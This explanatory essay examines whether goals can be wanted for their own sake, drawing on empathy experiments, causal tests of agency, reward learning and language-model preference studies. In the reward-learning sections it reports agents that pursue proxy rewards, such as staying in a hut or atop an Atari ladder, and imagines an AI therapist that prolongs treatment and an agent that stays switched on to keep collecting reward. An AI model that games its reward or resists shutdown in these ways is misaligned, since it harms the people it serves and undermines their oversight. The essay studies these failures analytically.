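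A psychological egoist can reply that people with high empathy want some other benefit for themselves, which they can't get by leaving. Several psychologists proposed such benefits, and Batson and others tried to test each one by letting people get it without helping. Perhaps the students helped Elaine because they expected to keep thinking about her after they left. But when Stocks, Lishner and Decker (2009), in *Altruism or Psychological Escape?*, led some people to believe that they would soon forget the person in need, those with high empathy still helped. People may also help to avoid feeling guilty. But in experiments that Batson and colleagues published in 1988, people with high empathy usually helped even when they had a good excuse not to, such as hearing that most others had refused.

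Another of the 1988 experiments tested whether people with high empathy help for the pleasure of coming to the rescue, in which case they should be disappointed when someone's troubles end without their help. They were just as pleased as when they had helped. In 1991 Batson and colleagues told some people that they would never hear how the person they helped had got on, and those with high empathy helped no less often.

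The clearest evidence for egoism came from Cialdini, Schaller and colleagues (1987), in *Empathy-Based Helping: Is It Selflessly or Selfishly Motivated?* They suspected that empathy makes people sad and that people help to cheer themselves up. They gave some participants a harmless drink or pill and told them it would keep their mood from changing for a while, so that they would believe helping couldn't improve it. This is very close to a severance test, and people with high empathy did help less. But Schroeder, Dovidio and colleagues found no clear drop in a similar experiment in 1988, and Batson and colleagues found in 1989 that people with high empathy still helped when they expected something else to cheer them up soon.

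These experiments test egoist theories one at a time, which can be misleading if people have more than one selfish reason to help, as with Alice's gift to charity. A student who would feel guilty if she refused, and would also enjoy having helped, might still help if an experimenter removed only one of these reasons. Experimenters would have to remove all the selfish reasons at once to rule this out.

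The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, in *Unto Others* (1998), accept that Batson's experiments refute some simple forms of egoism, but they think more complicated forms survive. They argue from evolution instead. Suppose one father wants his child to be safe, while another wants only to feel good, and looks after his child because he feels bad when the child is in danger. The second father needs an extra step between noticing the danger and acting. That step could fail, for instance if he didn't feel bad on that occasion or thought a drink would make him feel better. Sober and Wilson conclude that natural selection would probably have given parents a direct concern for their children, perhaps alongside selfish motives.

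Stich (2007) replies in *Evolution, Altruism and Cognitive Architecture* that the extra step need not be unreliable. Evolution could have given the selfish father a belief that he will feel terrible unless he helps his child, and made that belief so firm that no experience would change it. He would then look after his child just as reliably as a father who cared about the child directly.

This is also a problem for the belief-change argument, according to which instrumental goals lapse when the supporting belief changes. This father's belief never changes, and no experimenter could persuade him that a drink would work as well. His motives would still differ from the other father's, because he would stop helping if he somehow lost the belief, perhaps through a brain injury. So "for the child's own sake" would not be redundant, but we might never find out whether it was true.

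Stich, Doris and Roedder (*Altruism*, 2010) think that Batson's work has not settled the question, but they credit it with more progress than philosophers had made by argument and anecdote. That seems fair. An egoist who says that people help to stop feeling upset or to avoid guilt, unlike one who falls back on "psychic rewards", predicts what people will do if they can achieve this without helping. These predictions have mostly been false for people with high empathy.

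### When the agent can't adapt

Many machines can't change their behaviour in response to a severance test. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermostat. If someone replaced the heater with one that cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was too cold, so by their definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have made a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

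They say the same about most reinforcement learning programs. Engineers freeze such a program's policy when they finish training it. If salad stopped leading to health, a frozen program that had learned to get salads would go on getting them, whether its training had rewarded it for salad or for health. Retraining would reveal the difference. The test therefore shows what the training process favours, but gives little evidence of whether the finished program wants anything for its own sake.

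This limit doesn't apply to everything that engineers train. Ward and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to ask what GPT-4 intends, because it adapts to what users tell it during a conversation. Their C-4 example shows that the answer can be hard to interpret.

An agent also can't adapt if nothing it does affects what it wants. A prisoner in a windowless cell may long for sunshine for its own sake, but an experimenter who changed the weather would see no change in his behaviour. The standard for explanatory content allows for this, because in a cell with a shuttered window the prisoner would act differently from someone indifferent to sunshine. The test can reveal a goal only when the agent could act on it.

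### Where the list of variables stops

In the mouse's case, cheese counts as a terminal goal because nothing in the model depends on it. If Kenton and colleagues had added a variable for whether the mouse is hungry afterwards, cheese might have turned out to be a means of satisfying hunger. They acknowledge that if an agent's real goal is missing from a model, the test will pick out whatever leads directly to that goal.

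They illustrate this with someone who draws a blueprint for a thermometer so that it will give correct readings. In a model that includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the readings, correct readings are the goal. If we leave out the readings, the thermometer becomes the goal. If we leave out the blueprint but keep the readings, the thermometer becomes the decision. All three models are accurate about the parts they include.

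A modeller who stops at cheese can be wrong about the mouse, so "for its own sake" doesn't just mean that the modeller stopped there, as sceptics may think. To test the model, someone could add hunger to it, give the mouse cheese-flavoured wax that doesn't fill it up, and wait for it to notice. If the mouse then stops adapting to get the wax, it wanted cheese as a means. Saying that the mouse wants cheese for its own sake, without qualification, predicts that it would keep adapting whichever of the cheese's effects we removed. We can refute that prediction with one experiment but never prove it, since there may always be another effect that nobody has thought of.

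The test also applies only to effects, and people sometimes want a thing for the sake of something it doesn't cause. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to use logically independent variables, meaning that the value of one never rules out a value of another. For the man in the *Desire* entry, holding his tongue and being civil to the drunk outside his window are not independent, because nobody could yell at the drunk and still be civil to him. So no experimenter could let the man hold his tongue while making this irrelevant to whether he is civil.

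The same goes for one glove of a pair and for the blocks in the toy house. So a severance test can't settle whether the man who builds for fun wants to lay each block for its own sake, as Sylvan thinks, or for the sake of the whole activity, as Tenen's account implies.

### Whether the goal belongs to the mouse

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object more generally that nobody can objectively measure whether a system is directed toward a goal. They argue that a measurement only shows how well a researcher's model fits the system. Their main target is a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, who call a system goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is trying to maximise some utility. Rajcic and Søgaard don't discuss the severance test, but that test also relies on a model that a researcher has to choose.

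Rajcic and Søgaard's strongest argument is about how finely we should describe a goal. A mouse may want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese or just something to eat. It may or may not want cheese that it can't eat until tomorrow. If the cheese is the only yellow thing in the room, the mouse might be looking for something yellow. A tennis player may want to win a match, or to win it by a wide margin. We could keep adding details forever, and they see no general way to distinguish a goal from the same goal with one more condition.

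Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether researchers could find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks to do one of two sorting tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. That program did no better than guessing. They infer that goals are not directly encoded in networks. But these networks only sorted points into groups and did not pursue anything, so the result is weak evidence about mice or about machines that plan. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the failure may also be due to the kind of program they used to examine the networks.

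Rajcic and Søgaard's argument about detail seems right, but it doesn't show that goals depend on the observer. To find out whether the mouse is looking for cheese or for something yellow, we can put a yellow sponge on the left and see which way it goes when the ice changes. They could reply that we chose to ask about yellow things, and that another researcher might have asked about smells. That is true, so two researchers could describe the same mouse differently without either being wrong. But their choice of description doesn't determine whether the mouse crosses the ice for a sponge.

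## What goes wrong when a learner takes means for ends

Marklund and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that learns what Alice likes by watching what she chooses. When she chooses vegetables over ice cream, the assistant could explain her choice in two ways. Alice may enjoy vegetables more, in which case it should cook them more often. Or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case it should look for a healthier ice cream.

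Alice's possible motives are the same as Tom's and Helen's. But Helen's neighbour was only curious, whereas the assistant will use its conclusion to decide what Alice eats. If it wrongly decides that she enjoys vegetables, she will eat many dinners she dislikes, though she will at least stay healthy. Marklund and colleagues argue that the same mistake can do much more harm elsewhere, because a learner that treats a means as an end may pursue the means for ever and never reach the end.

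### A reward for the hut

Means and ends are easy to keep apart in some tasks. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of chess. A player cares about keeping her queen only insofar as it helps her win, so a programmer can assign a reward of 1 to a win, −1 to a loss and 0 to every other position. In more complicated tasks nobody can write down exactly what people want, so engineers use a *proxy*, an approximate reward function that they write by hand or train a program to learn.

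Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy r̂ *conflates* reward and value if it is a mixture of the two:

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

Here r is the person's true reward function, V is the value function under the best policy, and β (0 < β ≤ 1) is the share of value in the mixture. Multiplying the proxy by a positive number or adding a constant makes no difference. The model does not discount rewards, so V measures how far the rewards from a state onward exceed what the agent would collect at its long-run average rate.

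Their main example has three states, which we can picture as stages in climbing a mountain. A climber waits in the valley for a permit, which arrives each day with probability ε. Waiting has a reward of 0. She then goes up to a freezing hut, with a reward of −1, and the next day she can either stay there or go on to the summit, which has a large reward M. From the summit she has to return to the valley and wait for another permit. An assistant plans her trips to maximize her average daily reward.

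Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. If she climbs whenever she can, a trip takes 102 days on average: 100 in the valley, one in the hut and one at the summit. She earns 100 − 1 = 99 per trip, or 0.97 a day. The hut is unpleasant, but once she is there she already has her permit, which puts her 100 days ahead on average. Since an average day is worth 0.97, being in the hut is worth 97 more than being in the valley.

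Now suppose the assistant uses a proxy that is correct about the valley and the summit but gives the hut a reward of M/20, which is 5.

| | True reward | Value, compared with the valley | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hut | −1 | 97 | 5 |
| Summit | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Daily average if she climbs whenever she can | 0.97 | – | 1.03 |
| Daily average if she stays in the hut | −1 | – | 5 |

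Under the proxy, climbing earns an average of (5 + 100)/102 = 1.03 a day, while staying in the hut earns 5. So the assistant keeps her in the hut forever, and her true reward is −1 a day, the worst possible average.

This can happen even when value makes up only a small share of the proxy. A share of about 6% is enough to give the hut a twentieth of the summit's reward. The assistant will keep her at the hut whenever the proxy gives the hut more than 0.99, which requires a share of just over 2%.

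Marklund and colleagues prove in their first theorem that this can happen however small the share of value is. If the proxy contains at least a fixed share of value, then for a large enough M and a small enough ε, every policy that is best according to the proxy has a true average of −1. For a share of 1%, their proof guarantees this if the summit is worth more than 90,000 and the daily chance of a permit is below 1 in 300.

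The theorem shows that, for any given share of value, there is a mountain on which that share does harm. It doesn't follow that a slight mixture is harmful on every mountain. With M at 100 and ε at 0.01, a share of 1% gives the hut a proxy reward of about −0.02, and the climber goes on to the summit as she should.

### When the mistake is harmful

Marklund and colleagues trace the harm to two features of the environment. The agent can't often visit the states with high reward, and it can often visit some other state that has high value but a reward well below average. If permits came after ten days on average, climbing would earn 105/12 = 8.75 a day under the proxy, and the assistant would send her to the summit despite its mistake about the hut. The mistake would also do her no harm if the hut allowed guests only one night.

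Taking a means for an end is worst when the two compete for the agent's time. The climber can't be in the hut and at the summit on the same day, which makes the mistake more dangerous for the climber than for Alice, who can eat vegetables every evening and still be healthy.

The mountain example shows that taking means for ends isn't always harmless. Some people might expect it to be fairly harmless, because an agent rewarded for reaching states that people value should do tasks roughly as people would. The example doesn't show that engineers should never reward a means. They have a good reason to reward intermediate steps, since agents learn faster if they don't have to wait until the end of a task for any reward.

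Suppose an engineer used reward shaping, giving the assistant 6 extra points when the climber arrived at the hut and taking them back when she left. The first night would count for 5, as it does under the bad proxy, but each further night would count for −1, so the assistant would have no reason to keep her there. The bad proxy does harm because it awards the extra points again for every night she stays.

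A learned reward function could, in principle, be harmless in the same way. In 2024, Knox and colleagues studied a proxy that scores each action by how far it falls short of the best one available, which amounts to shaping with the value function as the potential. But when they trained agents on learned approximations of this proxy, the agents did poorly in several environments. If an approximation's rewards around a loop add up to more than zero, an agent can keep collecting reward by repeating the loop.

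### Why learning from choices mixes the two

Engineers often train a program to learn a reward function from people's choices, using a method that Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017. A person sees two short fragments of behaviour and picks the one she prefers. The learner models her as adding up the rewards in each fragment and usually picking the fragment with the higher total. It then fits the reward function that best explains her choices.

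When comparing fragments of behavior, people usually also consider what will happen next. In an example from Van Roy, a robot is looking for treasure in the corner of a grid, and only the treasure has any reward. Suppose one fragment shows the robot moving toward the corner and another shows it moving away, but neither shows it arriving. Both fragments have a total reward of zero, so the learner predicts that people will have no preference. People would in fact choose the fragment where the robot gets closer, and the learner can fit that choice only by assigning reward to squares near the treasure.

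In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) propose a more realistic model of how people choose. The person adds up the rewards in a fragment, plus the value of the state in which it ends. Her choices depend on her beliefs as well as her goals, because the value she gives to that last state depends on what she expects to follow.

We can apply this to Alice with some made-up numbers. Suppose ice cream has a reward of 2 for her and no further effects. Vegetables have a reward of −1, but she expects them to bring her 6 in better health later on, so their value is 5. The model uses the logistic function to turn the difference of 3 into a probability, and she chooses vegetables

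1/(1 + e⁻³) = 95%

of the time. A learner that expects her to compare only immediate rewards will conclude from this that vegetables have a reward 3 higher than ice cream, when it is actually 3 lower. Watching more of her dinners won't help, because she will keep choosing vegetables 95% of the time and the learner will become more confident in the wrong answer.

In their second theorem, Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Suppose people choose between pairs of single steps that start from the same state, and a series of such comparisons links all the states. With enough data, the standard method will learn a reward function equal to the value function plus a constant. Everything people value as a means will then look like an end, to exactly the extent that they value it.

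Their third theorem applies this to the mountain. A learner trained in this way will always keep the climber in the hut, as long as

M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²)

With ε at 0.01, she gets stuck below the summit whenever M is greater than about 1.01. Since the night in the hut lowers her total reward by 1, this will happen with almost any summit worth reaching. When people compare longer fragments, the learner finds a mixture of reward and value rather than value alone, but on some mountains that mixture is still enough to keep her from the summit.

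These theorems assume that people look ahead when they choose. Ho and colleagues found some support for this in 2015, when they studied people teaching by reward and punishment. The teachers often based their feedback on how good an action was, including its later effects, compared with the best one. Ho and colleagues also showed that a learner that treats such feedback as immediate reward can end up staying in states that have no reward.

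A learner could avoid the mistake by using the more realistic model. Marklund and Van Roy show that the learner can then work out a person's goals whatever that person believes about the future. Suppose Alice compares two fragments, one in which she eats vegetables and one in which she eats ice cream, and both end in the same state, with her equally healthy. The value of that state cancels out, so her choice reveals only which food she would rather eat.

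This comparison resembles a severance test and has a similar weakness. Alice has to believe that the ice cream has left her just as healthy. If she suspects that it will harm her health later, her choice will again partly reflect her beliefs. Marklund and colleagues suspect that separating means from ends perfectly may be too difficult, so they think it matters that mixing them even slightly can do harm.

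### From the mountain to real machines

The best evidence that this happens outside a three-state example comes from a video game. In 2018 Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games with learned reward functions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to reach the key needed to finish the level. One agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. A recording shows that its learned reward was high as it climbed, as one would expect if people had preferred clips of play in which it was getting closer to the key.

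The game has both features that make the mountain dangerous. Finishing the level ends the game, so the agent can do it only once, but it can stand at the top of a ladder indefinitely.

An agent can also get stuck without taking a means for an end. In another of the games, Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of catching him. It sometimes jumped up and missed. Marklund and colleagues think the learned reward function rewarded the agent for almost catching the suspect, which they count as a different kind of error.

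They also describe a possible AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask such patients to resist an urge, such as the urge to wash their hands, for a minute at first and then for longer. An AI that learned from professionals' choices might come to treat each short success as a reward. Cured patients would stop coming, so it could collect more reward by asking for only one minute of resistance every week. A company would presumably notice and correct this, but the AI might then start to treat some other step in the treatment as a reward.

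A stranger example is an agent whose only task is to shut itself down, but which has learned to find each step toward shutting down rewarding. It would then have a reason to stay on and keep taking those steps. Alignment researchers usually worry about a different case, in which an agent avoids being switched off because it has other things to do.

The therapist and shutdown examples are imaginary, and Marklund and colleagues prove the theorems about severe harm only for the three-state example. They also think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real cases, because few learned reward functions will be an exact mixture of reward and value. They have shown that the mistake can be disastrous and that a common method tends to produce it, but we don't yet know how often it causes serious trouble in practice.

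These examples are nevertheless a good answer to anyone who thinks "for its own sake" is redundant. An assistant that knows only that Alice wants vegetables can't tell whether to offer her a healthier ice cream. An assistant that thinks the climber wants the hut for itself will leave her there even if she is freezing. In both cases, the assistant needs to know what the want depends on.

But the argument doesn't require Alice to have any special attitude toward the things she wants for themselves. The reward for ice cream could represent a pleasure, a childhood loyalty to one brand or a habit she has never thought about, and the assistant should act the same way in each case. Frankfurt's idea of caring may well describe the climber's feelings about mountains, but the assistant could plan her trips correctly without it.

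### Whether language models value means as means

Marklund and colleagues study machines that learn people's goals. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether language models' own preferences have a structure of means and ends. They repeatedly asked a model which of two outcomes it would prefer, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty. They then assigned each outcome a utility, with some random variation, to predict the model's choices as well as possible.

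One test of whether a model values something as a means or as an end uses 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two final states. Each starting state leads to each final state with some probability. For example, working hard makes a promotion more likely. If the model values the starting states only as means, the utility it assigns to each one should be the average of the final states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

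Suppose a model gives a promotion a utility of 1 and no promotion a utility of −1. If hard work leads to promotion 70% of the time, its utility should be

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

and if coasting leads to promotion 20% of the time, its utility should be −0.6. A model that liked hard work for itself might give it 0.9 instead, and then no pair of rewards for the final states would fit all four numbers. The researchers looked for the rewards that fitted best and called the remaining error the *instrumentality loss*.

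The loss fell substantially as models became more capable, as measured by a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. This might only be because weaker models give more erratic answers, which would fit any pattern less well. To check, the researchers replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones, so that hard work made promotion less likely, and the loss was much higher. Random answers would not fit realistic probabilities any better than unrealistic ones, so the models' preferences do seem to follow how things usually happen.

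It is less clear that the models value hard work *because* it leads to promotion. People write approvingly about both, and a model could have learned to favour each from its training data without connecting them. The unrealistic probabilities don't rule this out, since people also write more approvingly about things that usually turn out well. If a model valued hard work as a means, and had been told the unrealistic probabilities and believed them, it would have lowered its utility for hard work, and the loss would have stayed low. So the high loss shows that the models' preferences match ordinary expectations, but not that the preferences would change if those expectations did.

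The final states, like the mouse's cheese, are final only because each scenario stops there. Most people want a promotion partly for the money, and a longer scenario might show that a model's utility for promotion depends on its utility for a higher salary.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the answers reflect preferences at all. They asked each question 20 times, ten with the options in each order, because models often favour whichever option has a particular label. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 92% of GPT-4o's choices in comparisons not used to fit them, against about 50% for a program that answered at random. Translating the questions into six other languages, changing the labels and adding typing errors made little difference.

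Other changes made more difference. A critic reran a different part of the study with a reworded question and found that GPT-4o's apparent preferences between the lives of people from different countries became much weaker. One of the researchers reported that such preferences also faded when models could reason before answering. Neither result concerns the test for means and ends, but both suggest caution about utilities based on one-letter answers. The models in the study also date from 2024 or earlier. *Utility Engineering* has since influenced other work, such as *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which uses the same approach to examine models' preferences about education.

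Even a reliable utility might not predict what a model does. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, the most capable models named the option with the highest utility a little over 60% of the time. That is far better than chance if there are many paintings, but the models were only saying what they would do.

A severance test would provide stronger evidence. Researchers could tell a model that a company awards promotions by lottery, then ask again how much it would like to work hard there. If the model valued hard work only as a means to promotion, its utility for hard work should fall. If it had merely absorbed a favourable attitude to hard work, there would be no reason for it to fall. The news might also lower the model's opinion of the company, just as mentioning C-4 may have changed more than GPT-4's beliefs about what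 the user knew. The researchers could partly check for this by asking how much the model would like to have lunch in the company's canteen.

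## How means turn into ends, and whether the two kinds stay distinct

Helen has eaten spinach for her health for so long that it is hard to say whether she still wants it only for that reason. Cases like hers are the main support for the view that the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals fits real people poorly. Richard Ngo, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2026 that such cases are the norm and that the distinction itself is confused.

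### Genes as payload and helpers

Ngo compares goals to genes. Suppose a biologist tried to sort a plant's genes into instrumental and terminal ones. The instrumental genes would produce traits that help the plant reproduce, while the terminal genes would be the payload, which plants pass down for its own sake.

Ngo points out that the model predicts quite well, though it sounds silly. The biologist could label as terminal the genes for chlorophyll, which are so important to plants that they hardly ever change. She would then expect the other genes to change gradually in whatever ways help pass on the chlorophyll genes, which is what biologists see.

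The genes for chlorophyll are stable because they appeared early and other genes came to depend on them, not because they are a payload. Later genes spread only if they worked well with the chlorophyll genes, and by now so much depends on chlorophyll that almost any change to it would break something else. A substitute could still take over if it left the rest of the plant working, but such a substitute is very hard to find.

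Ngo thinks human values develop in much the same way. People start with a few early values and find strategies for achieving them. These strategies become goals, which lead to further strategies. We can then describe a person by saying which of her goals have power over which others, and which she could most easily replace. Ngo sees no need to call any of them terminal, except when describing someone who has deliberately reorganised her goals to fit the theory.

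The analogy is a useful warning that a model can predict well in ordinary circumstances and still be wrong about why things happen. But it doesn't show that "terminal" is meaningless. If a new pigment did everything chlorophyll does, and did it better, the biologist's model predicts that plants would keep chlorophyll, while Ngo's account predicts that they would lose it. So calling the genes terminal is a substantive claim, though a false one. Looking at plants can't settle whether the same claim is false of people's goals.

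### What readers replied

One reader objected to the biology, arguing that any gene that could spread at the expense of the other genes in the same organism would do so, as some genes do. On this view, every gene is its own payload. The details of the analogy would then be wrong, but there would be no special class of terminal genes, which is what Ngo's argument requires.

Another reader couldn't see what Ngo had eliminated, since an account of early values and the strategies that serve them seemed to restate the old distinction between terminal and instrumental goals. This objection has considerable merit. Saying that Helen's wish for health has power over her wish for spinach, but not the reverse, seems to be another way of saying that she wants spinach as a means. A terminal goal would then be one that still has some influence on a person whatever happens to her other goals.

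Ngo could accept that translation and still have a point. Power can vary in degree, run in both directions and change over the years, whereas the words "terminal" and "instrumental" suggest two permanent kinds.

*Managed vs Unmanaged Agency*, a post written in reply to Ngo, tries to define this power. One process in a mind manages another if it can change it or shut it down without meeting lasting resistance. For example, someone who wants caffeine may decide on coffee, find the machine broken and have tea instead. If her plan to get coffee resisted being dropped, she would end up going to a café when tea would have done. The post treats management as a matter of degree, with most cases somewhat clustered toward the two extremes.

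A commenter on the post liked that goals could manage one another with nothing in overall charge. Others doubted that goals in a human brain resemble managers at all. They thought that a person plans for one goal at a time, with the same planning ability, while her other goals interrupt by making her feel better or worse about what she is doing. For example, someone who was trying to save money felt tempted to buy a pizza very quickly, before he could notice that it would cost something. If this fairly loose kind of management is typical, we should not expect people to drop a means promptly whenever it stops serving their ends.

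The most damaging reply to Ngo is that if strategies turn into goals, people who have done a job for thirty years should have grown to love it, and plenty of them haven't. People also love some things the first time they try them, having tried them for no particular purpose. Ngo needs to specify which strategies turn into goals. Otherwise, the account fits equally well the woman who came to love her job and the woman who never did, which was the complaint against terminal goals in the argument about martyrs.

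One commenter compared goals to a company, with the original goals as founders and the goals that serve them as employees. The founders hire people to help them, who hire others, and so on through layers of management. The company normally dismisses employees who stop being useful, but some become hard to dismiss, and the staff may eventually control the founders. Founders can also retire or be overthrown. For example, the commenter imagines someone who has valued honesty for itself since childhood and takes a job that rewards lying. After some moral reasoning, he concludes that honesty was only ever a means and starts deceiving people for the greater good.

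The company seems a better comparison than the plant because it allows most means to remain means. It also shows that how old a goal is says little about its status, since the honest man demoted one of his oldest goals. But a company has founders and employees, so anyone who adopts the comparison still distinguishes ends from means and adds that a goal can change from one to the other.

The same commenter asked why anyone should welcome this, since the founders would surely press a button that kept the company to its original purpose if pressing it had no downside. Ngo is more optimistic about new goals. He thinks people develop the vague values they had as children into richer ones, partly by finding compromises that satisfy much of each existing goal. Another reader replied that every new goal is a loss to the old ones, and Ngo answered that this is no more true of new goals than of new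 employees. The two sides disagree about what people should want to become, but they could accept the same description of what people are like now.

People may also get better over time at making their means serve their ends. One reader who thought so drew a comparison with American companies in the 1970s, when a common complaint was that managers had come to run them for their own comfort. Economists suggested paying managers partly in shares, so that they would gain when the owners did. Ngo had allowed for this kind of improvement when he said that someone could reorganise her goals to make the distinction sharper. The distinction would then be true of her, even though she had made it so. The honist man's case is a reason for caution, however, because he gave up something he had valued for itself while he thought he was reorganising his means.

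### Allport's sailor

Long before Ngo, Allport (1937) argued in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* that means regularly turn into ends. He was objecting to psychologists who traced every adult motive to a few instincts. On their view, the parental instinct drove both a collector of bric-a-brac and a kindly old philanthropist. Allport called the link between adult motives and earlier ones "historical, not functional", because adult motives grow out of the earlier ones but no longer depend on them, just as a grown tree no longer draws on its seed.

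In one of his examples, a man goes to sea to earn a living and later becomes a wealthy banker. He no longer needs the sea for anything, but he longs for it more than ever. In another, a young mother who didn't want her baby looks after him because she fears the neighbours and the law, or hopes for support in her old age. She comes to love him, and she still stands by him when he grows up to be a criminal who costs her money and brings her nothing but criticism.

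Allport also cites experiments, some of which support him much better than others. Rats that had learned a task when hungry often kept performing it when full. Rats that knew a short path to their goal kept taking a longer one for a time. Rats whose ears had been coated with an irritating film were still making extra cleaning movements about a month later, though their ears had healed. A mollusc that burrows with the tide kept the same rhythm for several days in a laboratory with no tide.

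Habit could explain what these animals did, as with the rats that kept pressing a lever for food they didn't want. Nobody would say that the mollusc burrows for the sake of burrowing.

The experiments on people are better evidence. People remember interrupted tasks better than finished ones, and return to them even when someone tries to stop them. This looks like adapting, and the tasks were often trivial, so it is hard to see what else the participants wanted from them. But the wish to finish a task goes away once the task is done, unlike a sailor's love of the sea, which lasts for decades.

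Allport adds that people tend to be interested in what they are good at. He takes this to show that skills turn into interests, as when a student enrols in a course because it meets at a convenient time and ends up devoted to the subject. That does happen, but the correlation alone can't show that it explains the pattern, because people also become good at things because they already liked them, and being good at something brings praise, which may keep them interested.

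His everyday cases are more persuasive than the evidence from rats, but they are anecdotes, and he doesn't rule out other motives. The banker may miss his youth. The mother may help her son because she would feel guilty if she didn't, which is one of the motives Batson had to test for in his experiments on helping strangers.

Allport took an objection from the psychologist William McDougall more seriously. If using a skill could turn it into a motive, the skills people use most should become their strongest motives. But adults walk and get dressed every day, and hardly anyone does either for its own sake.

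In response, Allport amended the theory, suggesting that only unfinished skills drive people. A child learning to walk walks for its own sake. Someone learning to drive has a strong urge to master it, but once she can drive without thinking, she drives only to get somewhere. An interest such as art or science lasts because nobody ever finishes with it.

This amendment supplies part of what Ngo's account lacks, because it predicts which jobs people will grow to love. A box packer learns all there is to know about the job within a week, so even thirty years of packing should not make it an end, whereas a cabinetmaker can always improve. A researcher could check this by following new employees in both kinds of work. But the amendment can't explain every case. Tom isn't trying to get better at eating spinach, and Allport concedes in a footnote that some people simply like going for walks.

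### A pianist in a hotel bar

Suppose Ruth begins playing the piano in a hotel bar at nineteen to pay her rent. At thirty-nine she still plays there, but she also practises on her days off and learns pieces no guest will ask for.

At nineteen, Ruth played only for the money, so playing was an instrumental goal. It has since become a terminal goal as well, and because it still pays the rent, she now has two reasons to play. Schmidtz's surgeon, Kate, had been looking for something to devote herself to, but Ruth didn't aim at the change.

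In Ngo's vocabulary, Ruth's need for money once had great power over her playing. She would have dropped the piano to wait tables if the hotel had paid waiters better. Since then she has chosen a flat with thick walls, married a drummer and made most of her friends through music. Money has lost much of its power over her playing, which now has more power over where she lives and whom she sees. If she gave up the piano now, a lot of other things would have to change.

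Ngo's vocabulary has an advantage in describing the years between. At twenty-nine, Ruth might have left the piano for double the pay but not for a tenth more, and it seems artificial to ask on which day playing became a terminal goal. But a defender of the distinction doesn't have to name a day. Ruth could have had a faint liking for playing at twenty, which grew stronger. Gradually coming to want something more for itself is no harder to understand than gradually coming to want money more.

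Ngo's vocabulary also covers facts that the other vocabulary leaves out. Someone who hears only that "she plays for its own sake" doesn't learn about the drummer or the flat, although both would make it harder for her to stop.

### Hard to replace and wanted for itself

Knowing how hard it would be to replace Ruth's playing doesn't tell us whether she wants it for itself, because many things are hard to replace without being terminal goals. A diabetic who depends on insulin arranges her meals and travel around it, but she would stop taking it the day a doctor cured her. As one of the replies to Ngo noted, competition tends to push everyone toward similar means, while their ends can differ more freely. Almost nobody could manage without money, for example, but few people are misers who want it for itself.

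Some terminal goals, on the other hand, are easy to replace. Tom, for instance, would be nearly as happy with chard as with spinach.

Imagine four pianists who work in the same bar and play equally well. The manager offers each a job at reception for slightly more money. Later, somebody guarantees each pianist everything that playing leads to, such as her pay, visa and friendships, whether or not she plays.

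| Pianist | Offered the job at reception | Guaranteed everything that playing leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Plays for the money, and would do any job that paid as well | Takes it | Has no reason to play |
| Plays for the money, and has a visa that allows only musical work | Refuses | Has no reason to play |
| Enjoys playing, and enjoys talking to guests just as much | Takes it | Still has a reason to play |
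| Loves playing, and has built her life around it | Refuses | Still has a reason to play |

We can predict what each pianist does about the job from how hard her playing is to replace, and what she does about the guarantee from whether she wants to play for its own sake. Someone who knew only one of these facts about a pianist would have to guess the other.

People can easily confuse the two. If somebody guaranteed the pianist only her pay, she would keep playing because she would still need the visa to stay in the country, and an observer might conclude that she loved music. Her playing serves more than one purpose, like Alice's gift to charity. After fifteen years, Helen's spinach may do so too, perhaps by giving her something to talk about with the greengrocer.

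Ngo's analogy contains only one of these combinations. The genes for chlorophyll are like the pianist with the visa, hard to replace but unimportant in themselves. The analogy shows that a goal could look terminal merely because so much depends on it, but it gives no reason to think that the pianist who loves playing is really like the one with the visa.

Ngo could reply that he also speaks of power, and that the need for money and residence has all the power over the playing of the pianist with the visa. That would give the right prediction about the guarantee, but it would do so because "has power over" here means that one goal depends on another, as a means depends on its end. So replaceability is a useful addition to the distinction but can't replace it, and power can replace it mainly because it is much the same notion.

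A commenter replying to Ngo used replaceability more carefully. When this commenter asks why a task is worth doing, the answers end in something like "because it's beautiful". The commenter could swap many of the tasks along the way for others and still satisfy the wish for beauty or understanding. On this view, a task is a means if the person could replace it *without losing what she wanted it for*. When the pianist plays to keep her visa, playing is hard to replace, but it is still a means, because she would lose nothing she cared about if a lawyer found another way for her to stay in the country. The commenter also admits that writing has the qualities of both a means and an end, which makes it a confusing goal.

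### Values that answer to experience

A person can want something with no further purpose in mind, yet keep wanting it only because it has turned out well. In another online discussion, a commenter suggested that many human values are like this, such as an experienced player's sense that a move in the board game Go is elegant. The sense of elegance feels as though it concerns the move itself, but it is useful because elegant moves tend to be good ones, and it changes as the player gains experience. The commenter guessed, without much confidence, that such values may be more basic than a fixed utility function combined with changing beliefs, and wished that someone knew a simple mathematical model for them.

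Suppose a computer program proves that a shape the player has always found elegant tends to lose. She will probably stop playing it that afternoon, because she wants to win, but still find it lovely when she sees it in an old game. After beating people who use it a few hundred times, she may begin to find it clumsy. Her liking therefore seems connected to winning, since it can fade as she keeps beating the shape. But she doesn't seem to have liked it only because she thought it won games, since it would then have lost its appeal as soon as she believed the program.

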